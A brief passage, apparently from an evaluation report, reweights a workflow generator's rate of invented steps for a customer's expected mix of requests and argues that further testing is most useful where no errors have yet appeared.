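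The overall rate of 10% applies only to this even mix of conditions. Suppose that 90% of the customer's real requests need a familiar step that exists, 6% need a new one, 2% need one that has been removed and 2% need one that never existed. The expected output-level rate is about 1%. But the zero in the first row comes from only 50 workflows, so the true rate there could be as high as 5.8%, which would raise the customer's rate to about 6%. Further testing is therefore most useful on requests for familiar steps that exist, even though the generator has not yet invented anything in that condition.
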